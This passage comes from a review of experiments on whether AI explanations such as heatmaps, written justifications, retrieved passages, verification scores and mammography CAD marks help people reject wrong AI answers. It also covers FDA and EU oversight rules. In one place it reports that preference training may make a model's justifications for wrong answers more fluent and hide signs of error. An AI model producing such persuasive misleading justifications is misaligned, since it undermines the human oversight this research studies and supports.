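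Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave other participants the same route in words, such as "left, left, up, right". The words contained the same information as the drawing but took much longer to follow. People given the words accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation. People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. Doctors have far stronger reasons to be right, but they also have limited time for each patient.

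The largest effect came from turning the AI's path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong answers in about 45 decisions. However, software that can detect when its path has crossed a wall could withhold the answer instead, and a diagnostic tool cannot detect its own mistakes this way.

Even the ordinary drawn path visibly crossed a wall every time the AI was wrong. This design guaranteed that the explanation would look different when the answer was wrong, a condition heatmaps often fail to meet. The experiments show that people will use a decisive clue if it takes little effort to find. A heatmap offers no such clue when a model mistakes pneumonia for heart failure.

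### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a large improvement from heatmaps in an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory. In the experiment, 48 workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 14% of them defective. Every worker saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100 for each board, and about half also saw a heatmap. The researchers ran a similar experiment online, in which 113 U.S. radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays.

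The table shows how often people accepted the AI's right and wrong outputs, with discrimination and the criterion calculated from those averages.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
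| Discrimination (d′) | 2.61 | 4.06 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

Factory workers who saw heatmaps accepted more correct AI outputs and fewer incorrect ones. Their ability to tell the two apart improved sharply while their overall tendency to accept outputs hardly changed, which is what a useful explanation should achieve.

The radiologists' results look different. With heatmaps, they accepted 49.2% of the AI's wrong outputs, up from 42.3%, so the heatmaps did not help them catch errors. They also accepted more right outputs, and most of the change was a shift towards acceptance. If their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones had stayed the same, this shift would have raised their acceptance of right outputs to about 78%. The actual figure was 82.1%, so the heatmaps may have improved that ability a little as well as making radiologists more trusting.

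Senoner and colleagues reported that heatmaps improved radiologists' performance, but the whole gain came from fewer false alarms on healthy chests, not from better error detection. Average accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, weighted equally, rose from 79.1% to 83.8%, while both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. The AI alone found only 71.4%, so radiologists in both groups often overruled it when it had missed a lesion.

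The two tasks differed in how easily people could check a coloured area. The factory's heatmaps were anomaly maps, which highlight places where a product looks different from a faultless one. Each worker also had a photograph of a faultless board, and could compare the coloured area with the same place in the photograph to see whether a component was missing. The map was closer to a marked region than to a Grad-CAM map because it indicated where the suspected defect was.

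Radiologists had no picture of the same chest without disease, so although the heatmap could direct their attention to a faint spot, they still had to decide whether it was a lesion or a blood vessel seen end-on. Expertise seems to explain less of the difference. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task online with untrained people, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7-point improvement among factory workers.

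The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five circuit boards in one experiment and five X-rays in the other. The factory percentages are consistent with workers accepting 15 of 110 wrong outputs without heatmaps and 4 of 130 with them. That difference was statistically significant, but it depends on how visible the defects were in five photographs. The main text gives no significance test for the radiologists' increase in accepted errors, and one or two unusual X-rays could account for it.

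### Arguments for and against an answer

Written explanations usually defend the AI's answer. Showing arguments for and against the answer instead gives reviewers at least some reasons to reject it when it is wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried this with questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, whom they expected to understand the explanations but rarely be able to solve the problems.

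Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either an argument for it, arguments for and against it, the model's full reasoning, or a summary of that reasoning. The last two columns of the table come from the acceptance rates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
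|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

When people saw arguments on both sides, 40.9% of the answers they judged correct were wrong, compared with 47.3% when they saw no explanation. If they had accepted every answer, 50% would have been wrong. People also accepted errors least often when they saw two-sided arguments.

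In Palod and colleagues' study, two-sided arguments and full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy, 60.4%. Full reasoning led to a slightly higher d′, which measures how well people separate right answers from wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided format truly improved that ability. People who saw full reasoning were more willing to accept answers in general, so they accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Those who saw two-sided arguments were as willing to accept answers as people who saw no explanation. A hospital that worries most about missed errors might therefore prefer two-sided arguments, even if they are no more informative.

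The evidence for any difference is also weak. The percentages are consistent with people accepting wrong answers in 52 of 96 decisions with no explanation and 45 of 96 with two-sided arguments. Chance could easily produce a gap of seven, and the main text includes no significance tests.

Two-sided arguments may help people who are unsure of an answer more than people who already know it. On problems that people thought they might solve with more time, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone. On the few problems where they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 61.5% correctly with the arguments and 80.0% without them. An objection may make someone doubt what they already know, which would be a disadvantage for a radiologist who recognises a disease at once.

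A two-sided explanation could still supply what was missing from the written reasons for melanoma described earlier. A layperson who reads that a mole is uneven could also read that harmless moles are often uneven. But a language model can produce an objection to any answer, right or wrong, so readers can't tell whether an answer is wrong just from seeing an objection. They need to be able to judge how serious the objection is.

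### The same kind of text on puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues found that written explanations could be the worst format on one task and the best on another. One experiment used visual puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, and the other used logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT. Each person answered ten questions, and the AI was wrong on four of them.

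On the puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanation accepted 84.2% of its right answers. When the model was wrong, they found the correct answer 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any format. People who saw the model's probability for each option accepted 75.8% of its right answers and found the correct answer 37.5% of the time when it was wrong. The differences between formats were not statistically significant, though they came close for how often people corrected the model's errors.

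On the LSAT questions, the language model's text did best on both measures.

| LSAT questions | Right answers accepted | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People who saw the model's text accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so a general shift towards acceptance cannot explain the result. They were the only group more accurate than the AI alone, at 72.5% compared with 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

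Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written questions. A reader can compare each step of an argument with the passage, but for a visual puzzle they have to translate the words back into shapes and positions. If this is correct, written explanations would be less suited to most medical images, which resemble the puzzles. It would also fit the experiment in which radiologists benefited from step-by-step reasoning, since their cases came with a written history.

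The tasks also used different models to write the explanations, ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT answers and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles. The probabilities for the puzzles came from a specialised network. The difference in results might therefore reflect the quality of the explanations or the mistakes each model made. Probabilities probably did poorly on the LSAT because the model often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities.

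The significance of the LSAT gain in error recovery is also uncertain. With 20 people per group, the gain amounts to 38 corrected errors out of 80, compared with 22. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic and effect size for error recovery as for overall accuracy. Two different measures would hardly ever match exactly, so one of the results may be a copying error.

A smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues measured the effect of the AI's answer separately from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation, so the explanation didn't help them notice errors. Their confidence still rose after they saw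 it.

### Passages and documents to check against

An AI tool can show the evidence behind an answer instead of an argument for it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches in a study of 162 people recruited online. The participants checked 15 AI answers about three news articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

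One group could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard word-matching search ranked closest to the answer. The remaining group saw a language model's explanation.

Irons and colleagues report accuracy and the overall acceptance rate, and these determine how often people accepted right and wrong answers. With $H$ and $F$ again standing for those two rates, and 70% of the answers right:

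$$\text{accuracy}=0.7H+0.3(1-F)\qquad \text{acceptance}=0.7H+0.3F$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

$$F=\frac{\text{acceptance}-\text{accuracy}+0.3}{0.6}$$

The last four rows of the table use this calculation and are approximate.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
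| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.3 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

People given written explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, more than twice as many as either of the other groups. But they were only slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The groups differed almost entirely in how readily they accepted an answer.

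By the same calculation, the retrieved paragraphs did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones any better than the full article did. People who saw the paragraphs were somewhat more cautious and accepted less than 70% of the answers, although 70% were right. The main benefit was speed, since they took about 13 seconds less per judgment and were not significantly less accurate.

The experiment's design also put written explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers had prompted the language model to justify each answer, although they told participants that a different AI would check it. The model's explanations sometimes included objections to wrong answers anyway. Participants might have accepted fewer mistakes if the model had been prompted to look for errors. Still, the skin experiment used a similar design, in which GPT-4V generated a justification for whatever label the classifier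 had chosen.

Short extracts can leave out evidence. When an answer combined information from several parts of an article, people who had the whole article were significantly more accurate than people who had written explanations. They also seemed more accurate than people who had paragraphs from the article, but that difference was not significant. An enlarged view of one part of an X-ray could also leave out evidence if the diagnosis depends on comparing both lungs.

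Links to sources may help even when people usually don't open them. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people answered factual questions with a language model's help. According to Palod and colleagues, the model's explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources, or inconsistencies within an explanation, reduced reliance on wrong answers. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues note in *Show me the evidence* (2026) that people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The experimenters had checked the sources for quality, so Warren and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from how credible the sources looked. In practice, a wrong answer could also come with a credible-looking source.

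Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI had got wrong. The screen gave them one-click access to two supporting documents for each claim, and about 64% of participants opened both documents every time. Participants accepted 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

Adding a written explanation made little difference. The group that saw reasons for the verdict accepted 39.5% of wrong verdicts, the group that saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty accepted 32.1%, and the control group, which saw neither, accepted 35.5%. All three groups had a d′ close to 1.0. People who had a written explanation were less likely to open all the documents, but they did not accept significantly more errors.

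Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. People could either accept a verdict or choose "do more research", which they might do without suspecting an error. This made it easier to avoid accepting a wrong verdict than if they had needed to give their own answer.

A radiologist always has the image available, just as people in these experiments had the article or the documents, but interpreting it is difficult. A hazy patch on an X-ray rarely contradicts a diagnosis as clearly as a paragraph that names Scotland contradicts an answer of Canada.

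### Scores that check the explanation against the image

Another approach is to have software check the explanation and show the reviewer the result. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) introduced two scores for explanations written by vision-language models. One measures whether the details in the explanation are in the image, and the other measures whether those details favour the model's answer over the alternatives.

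For the visual fidelity score, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, such as whether there is a clock on the building. A vision-language model then answers them using the image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

For the other score, which they call contrastiveness, the software hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation. Another model then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each answer. If $p_0$ is the support for the model's chosen answer and $p_j$ is the support for each possible answer, including the chosen one, the score is:

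$$S_{\text{contrast}}=\frac{p_0}{\sum_j p_j}$$

In one example, a model's answer is that a photograph was taken at noon, when the right answer is afternoon. Its explanation mentions a clock but not the time on it, and incorrectly describes shadows from a sun at its highest point. Half of the checked details are in the photograph, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation's support for "noon" is 0.98 and for "afternoon" 0.72, which gives a contrastiveness of about 0.57. Multiplying visual fidelity by contrastiveness gives 0.29, a warning that the answer may be wrong.

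He and colleagues showed people questions about everyday photographs, together with a model's answers and explanations, and asked whether the answers were correct. Adding the combined score improved the accuracy of people's judgments by 11.1 percentage points. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 15.4 points and the share of right answers they rejected fell by 5.3 points, so they got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They also did better than people who saw a random number in place of the score, so the benefit did not come just from seeing a number.

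The participants could not see the photographs. He and colleagues designed the scores partly for blind people, who may depend on a model's description. A radiologist can see the X-ray and may already notice that a described shadow isn't there, so the scores would add less. The accuracy figures also exclude cases where participants said they were unsure.

Calling the same score "AI confidence" worked about as well as using its real name. People seem to have benefited from a number that tended to be lower for wrong answers, whatever it measured. Similarly, Chapagai and colleagues found that a chest X-ray model's confidence was a better warning of errors than its heatmap. In the study by He and colleagues, people also judged answers more accurately when the scores more closely matched the model's actual accuracy.

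Replacing the scores with text had mixed effects. A list of the details the software had confirmed helped people slightly more than the fidelity score alone. But people were less accurate when they saw a description of the other answers the explanation supported than when they saw the contrastiveness score. A list of unconfirmed details might be more useful to a radiologist, because each item is something to look for on the image.

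The scores also worked better on some sets of questions than others. The combined score was on average 0.30 higher for right answers than for wrong ones on the everyday photographs, 0.13 higher on questions from academic subjects, and only 0.06 higher on photographs taken by blind people. He and colleagues attribute the weakest result mainly to strict marking that counted some valid answers as wrong. Checking would be harder in a medical version, because the checking model would have to recognise subtle findings. If it shared the first model's biases, it might confirm an enlarged heart that was not there.

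### Making people think before they accept

Some designs change how people see the AI's answer without changing the explanation. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, which make people stop and think, for example by delaying the AI's output or asking them to answer first. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people in that study accepted fewer wrong AI answers but also fewer right ones. They did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

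This looks more like a shift in the criterion than an improvement in discrimination. Zhu and colleagues likewise describe cognitive forcing as reducing overreliance without making reliance more appropriate. In the invented example from the start, reviewers without explanations accepted 85% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones. If a forcing function lowered the acceptance rate for wrong outputs to 40% and left discrimination unchanged, the rate for right outputs would fall to about 78%. Among 100 outputs, 80 of them right, reviewers would catch two more errors and reject about five more right outputs.

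Catching more AI errors at the expense of rejecting more correct advice could be worthwhile in medicine if an accepted error might kill a patient and a needless rejection led only to a second look, but it might not be if every rejection meant an invasive test. A hospital could get a similar effect by warning its doctors to be more sceptical, so it should compare the forcing function with that simpler measure.

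Asking doctors to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's gives them a judgment of their own to compare with it, which might protect them from seeing an ambiguous image as the AI has labelled it. The dermatology experiment compared this order with showing the AI's answer first and found no difference in final accuracy.

In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they had the lowest confidence in their own initial answer, and 35.9% of the time when they had the highest. Keeping a confident answer helps catch errors only if people are more confident when they are right. If a doctor's mistaken expectation leads to the same wrong answer as the model's, having the doctor answer first won't expose the error.

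### Comparing images with images

An explanation can also be a counterfactual image, a copy of the patient's image that software has edited just enough to reverse the model's answer. For the patient with obesity whom the model wrongly rated as having heart failure, the software would produce a similar X-ray that the model rated as normal, and the doctor could compare the two to see what had to change.

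This format could reveal cues that a heatmap cannot show. If the edited X-ray had the same heart and lungs but less soft tissue around the chest, the doctor would have reason to suspect that the model had used the patient's weight. The doctor could also see a change in sharpness across the whole film, which has no single location for a heatmap to mark. But if the software also changed the heart because thinner patients in its training data tended to have smaller hearts, the comparison would make the diagnosis look medically sound.

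Patch matching pairs parts of the current image with the parts of past images that the model treats as most similar. A doctor could check whether a hazy area on an X-ray really resembles the matched area in a confirmed case of pneumonia. This is more precise than comparing two whole X-rays, and the doctor can do it without knowing how the model works.

The choice of past cases would matter a great deal. In the dermatology experiment, all the similar images had the AI's predicted label, and people accepted more of its errors. Showing matching patches only from pneumonia cases could be just as one-sided. Showing the best matches from heart failure patients beside them would let the doctor see whether the haze fitted one disease better or both equally well.

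Researchers could test either format the way Senoner and colleagues tested heatmaps, by adding it to the same right and wrong AI answers and comparing acceptance rates.

### What the successful formats have in common

In the maze and factory studies, a wrong answer usually conflicted with something people could see. The explanation showed them where to look, so they could find the conflict quickly, and they needed little training to recognise it. The radiologists had a similar heatmap and far more expertise, but nothing on the screen allowed them to determine whether a coloured spot was a lesion. This supports Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability.

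Several successful formats also brought in information from outside the model's argument. The factory workers had a reference photograph, and He and colleagues used a separate check of the image. When Zhu and colleagues tried to improve written justifications, only methods that added outside information helped. The LSAT text is a partial exception, because the model wrote it alone, but readers could compare it with the question.

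Making models more capable may not be enough to make their explanations better for catching errors. Zhu and colleagues tested a small language model on grade-school maths problems at four stages of its training. When AI raters saw the model's justifications for wrong answers they had previously misjudged without one, they caught 71.7% of the errors at an intermediate stage, but only 60.2% after the model's training on preferences between responses. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes wrong justifications more fluent and removes signs of error. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to write justifications that were less useful for judging their answers. Most of this evidence comes from AI raters, so people might respond differently.

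For prior-driven errors, the outside information must also be free of the expectation that caused the error. A second model trained on similar patients might make the same link between obesity and heart failure. An earlier X-ray of the same patient would be a better reference, because the patient's weight would probably be similar in both images and a new area of haze would stand out. The doctor would still have to decide whether the haze was pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart.

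## Marked images and explanation rules in routine practice

In most of the experiments described so far, people used an AI tool for one short session and saw many errors. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer may use the same tool for years, and only about five of every 1,000 mammograms (breast X-rays) belong to a woman who will be diagnosed with cancer within a year. Breast screening also has the longest record of using images with marked regions in daily practice.

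### Marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs follow-up. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Early tests measured how many cancers the software could mark on selected mammograms, and the results looked good. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

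By then, a 2007 study by Fenton had linked the software to lower accuracy and 19.7% more biopsies in everyday practice. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* describes the study, which covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities. At the seven facilities that adopted CAD, radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of healthy women, down from 90.2%. They caught 84.0% of cancers, up from 80.4%, but chance could explain that rise because the CAD group had only 156 cancers.

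By those unadjusted figures, radiologists' ability to tell cancers from healthy breasts hardly changed, with a d′ of 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after. They mainly became more willing to call women back for more tests. However, an adjusted comparison across all 43 facilities found significantly lower accuracy with CAD.

Supporters of CAD objected that radiologists had used it for only 7% of the mammograms, and that the radiologists who read with it were different from those who read without it. A study by Gromet, by contrast, found that CAD helped radiologists catch more cancers with only a small rise in recalls. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found that recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at facilities that adopted CAD, while the share of cancers caught did not change.

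Lehman and colleagues answered part of the objection by comparing the same radiologists' readings with and without CAD. They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, and 107 of these radiologists had used CAD for only some of their readings.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women cleared, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
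| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cancers caught, radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Healthy women cleared, radiologists who read both ways | 90.7% | 89.6% |

CAD brought no overall improvement, even after the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with it. With CAD, radiologists found slightly more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, but they did not find invasive cancer more often.

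The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD caught a significantly smaller share of cancers with it, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because the result comes from a subgroup, and radiologists may have used CAD for harder cases. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At about five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, those would include roughly 230 cancers, so the difference amounts to about 14.

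The number of false marks helps explain why CAD did so little. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues cite, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women but also place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. A radiologist would have to dismiss nearly all the marks and still act on the one showing the extra cancer.

CAD did better as a substitute for a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a British trial with 31,057 women. Most had their mammograms read both by two people and by one person using CAD. According to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*, the two approaches performed equally well. Single reading with CAD could save staff time, but this result does not show how readers handled the software's mistakes.

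### Cancers that the software left unmarked

A missing mark can also mislead a reader. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues tested this in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), using 60 cases, half of them cancers. CAD had correctly marked only ten of the 30 cancers. Twenty readers saw the cases with CAD's output, and 19 others saw them without it. The table shows how often readers recalled the patient.

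| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct mark (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women with marks (12) | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy women with no marks (18) | 6% | 12% |

Experienced readers later judged that some of the cancers were probably impossible to see. After six of these were excluded, readers still recalled significantly fewer of the unmarked cancers with CAD (33%) than without it (54%).

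Part of this difference may have come from a general reluctance to recall patients, because readers with CAD recalled fewer in every category, including cancers with a correct mark. If that reluctance had been equally strong for unmarked cancers, it would have lowered their recall rate from 54% to about 40%. The actual rate was 33%, so the missing marks probably lowered it further. But Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the readers.

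Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could cause a reader to miss a cancer. The reader may search an unmarked mammogram less carefully, or may notice something odd and take the lack of a mark as a sign that it is harmless. Taking it that way can be reasonable when the software marks nearly everything suspicious. The readers had used CAD in an earlier trial where it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them that this set was different.

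Some of the readers didn't notice this. Five of the ten who returned a questionnaire said CAD's marks were more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting. Newer software can have a similar effect. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports that radiologists caught 71% of the cancers an AI had missed when they read alone and 39% when they used the AI.

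These studies apply only indirectly to modern saliency maps because the marks from CAD and the aneurysm tool were the tools' answers, not explanations of those answers. Like a missing mark, a missing map could still reassure a reader. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps appeared only for scores above 50, so when the model missed a disease, the reader would have seen a plain X-ray.

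### What current products display

Many image-reading products show no explanation. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, catalogued 104 AI products that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Of these, 59% were triage tools, which flag urgent scans so that a doctor reads them sooner. Their output is a yes-or-no flag, with no marks on the image. Another 19% were detection tools, which mark suspected lesions. Most of the rest gave a score or category to help with diagnosis, with or without marks.

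Showing a location was by far the most common form of explanation. Five products described the finding in words, five gave measurements, one showed similar past cases, and none showed counterfactual images. McNamara and colleagues put boxes and heatmaps in the same category, so the number of products that display a true saliency map can't be determined from their totals. The catalogue is also three years old, and the FDA's list of AI devices of all kinds had passed 1,400 entries by the end of 2025.

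One current mammography product combines several displays. It gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100, according to *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. An image in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* shows diamonds around calcium deposits, circles around soft-tissue lesions, and a risk category for the whole examination. In a test on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, radiologists distinguished cancers better with the product than without it. The test cannot show which of its displays made the difference.

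No screening trial or deployment study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have separated the effect of the display from the effect of the AI's answer, so hospitals have no direct evidence from routine care on whether these displays help doctors reject wrong answers.

Such a trial would need to be very large to study missed cancers. Suppose that five in 1,000 mammograms show cancer, that the AI misses one cancer in ten, and that a new display raises the share of those missed cancers that radiologists catch from 50% to 60%. Detecting that improvement reliably would take about 770 cancers missed by the AI, and therefore about 1.5 million mammograms. False alarms are much more common, so a trial would need far fewer women to test whether a display helps radiologists reject them.

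### What European and US rules require

The European Union's AI Act classes most AI in medical devices as high-risk and requires human oversight, as Elnaeem (2026) notes in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as a consideration but does not prescribe a heatmap or any other format.

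As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2028. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI, but this right covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring and does not generally extend to medical devices.

US law uses explanations for a different purpose, to decide whether software counts as a medical device. Some software that gives doctors recommendations is exempt if it lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so they need not rely mainly on the software. In its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the FDA says developers can support this review with a plain-language account of the software's logic, data and limits.

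However, the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. An AI tool that reads X-rays remains a medical device however well it explains its answers. It does not need a heatmap to be cleared, as shown by the many triage tools in McNamara and colleagues' catalogue that the FDA cleared without marks or explanations. The main study the FDA requires for a triage tool tests the AI's accuracy without a doctor.

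The clinical experiments give little reason to think that adding a heatmap would be enough to meet the European oversight duty. Clinicians who saw heatmaps from badly biased models still made many more errors than they did without AI. A developer would have a stronger case if it measured how often doctors accept the tool's right and wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* similarly recommends that tests of explanations cover whether clinicians detect failures and when they override the AI.

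### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians often say they want explanations. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed ten AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI for chest X-rays daily for four years. Participants wanted to know why a tool had flagged something but did not expect to understand the whole model. One radiologist said heatmaps and confidence levels were the most useful information, and another said she trusted the AI more when it showed a confidence level.

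The interviewers asked directly about heatmaps and confidence, which may have prompted some of these answers. They also showed participants no AI outputs, so the interviews couldn't test whether anyone would catch more errors with a heatmap. Two reviews from 2026 report similar attitudes. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites work in which clinicians viewed explanations positively. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* cites studies in which clinicians accepted AI more readily when they could understand its results, but greater acceptance helps only when the AI is right.

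How much people like an aid can differ from how much it helps them. Alberdi's readers praised the marks in a set where CAD missed most of the cancers. In the proposal-screening experiment, written reasons made evaluators follow the AI more often without improving their decisions.

Some of the Thai radiologists described a more promising way to catch errors. They had learned which findings their tool often got wrong, and they rechecked those. A hospital could give new staff a list of the tool's common errors. Newly qualified doctors might benefit most from the list, since one radiologist with 28 years' experience thought they were more likely to trust the AI without question.

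### Accountability and the right to object

Explanations may be worth having even if they don't help doctors catch errors. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, argue that clinicians cannot justify or contest a recommendation they do not understand. According to Elnaeem, responsibility remains with people because no current framework transfers any of it to software. A doctor who has to defend a diagnosis to a colleague, a patient or a court needs better grounds than a high score from an AI.

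A heatmap does little to help a doctor justify a diagnosis. If a patient with obesity disputes a diagnosis of heart failure and asks which findings support it, a red patch over one lung would not answer the question. A named finding with a marked region would give another doctor something specific to dispute. Even then, the doctor's own reading of the X-ray would justify the diagnosis better than the AI's stated reasons, which may not be what produced its answer.

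Explanations could also be used to blame the doctor. If a tool displayed a heatmap over the collarbones and the doctor still accepted its diagnosis of pneumonia, a hospital or developer might argue that the doctor had been warned. The biased-model experiment suggests that most doctors could not have recognised the warning, in which case blaming them would be unfair.

Good records would help establish who was responsible for an error. The review of AI in cancer surgery recommends audit logs that record the software version in use, along with a process for reviewing incidents. If the logs also recorded the AI's answer, what the doctor saw on the screen and the doctor's decision, investigators could work out whether the model, the display or the doctor's judgment had failed. *Evaluating Explainability* adds that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit.
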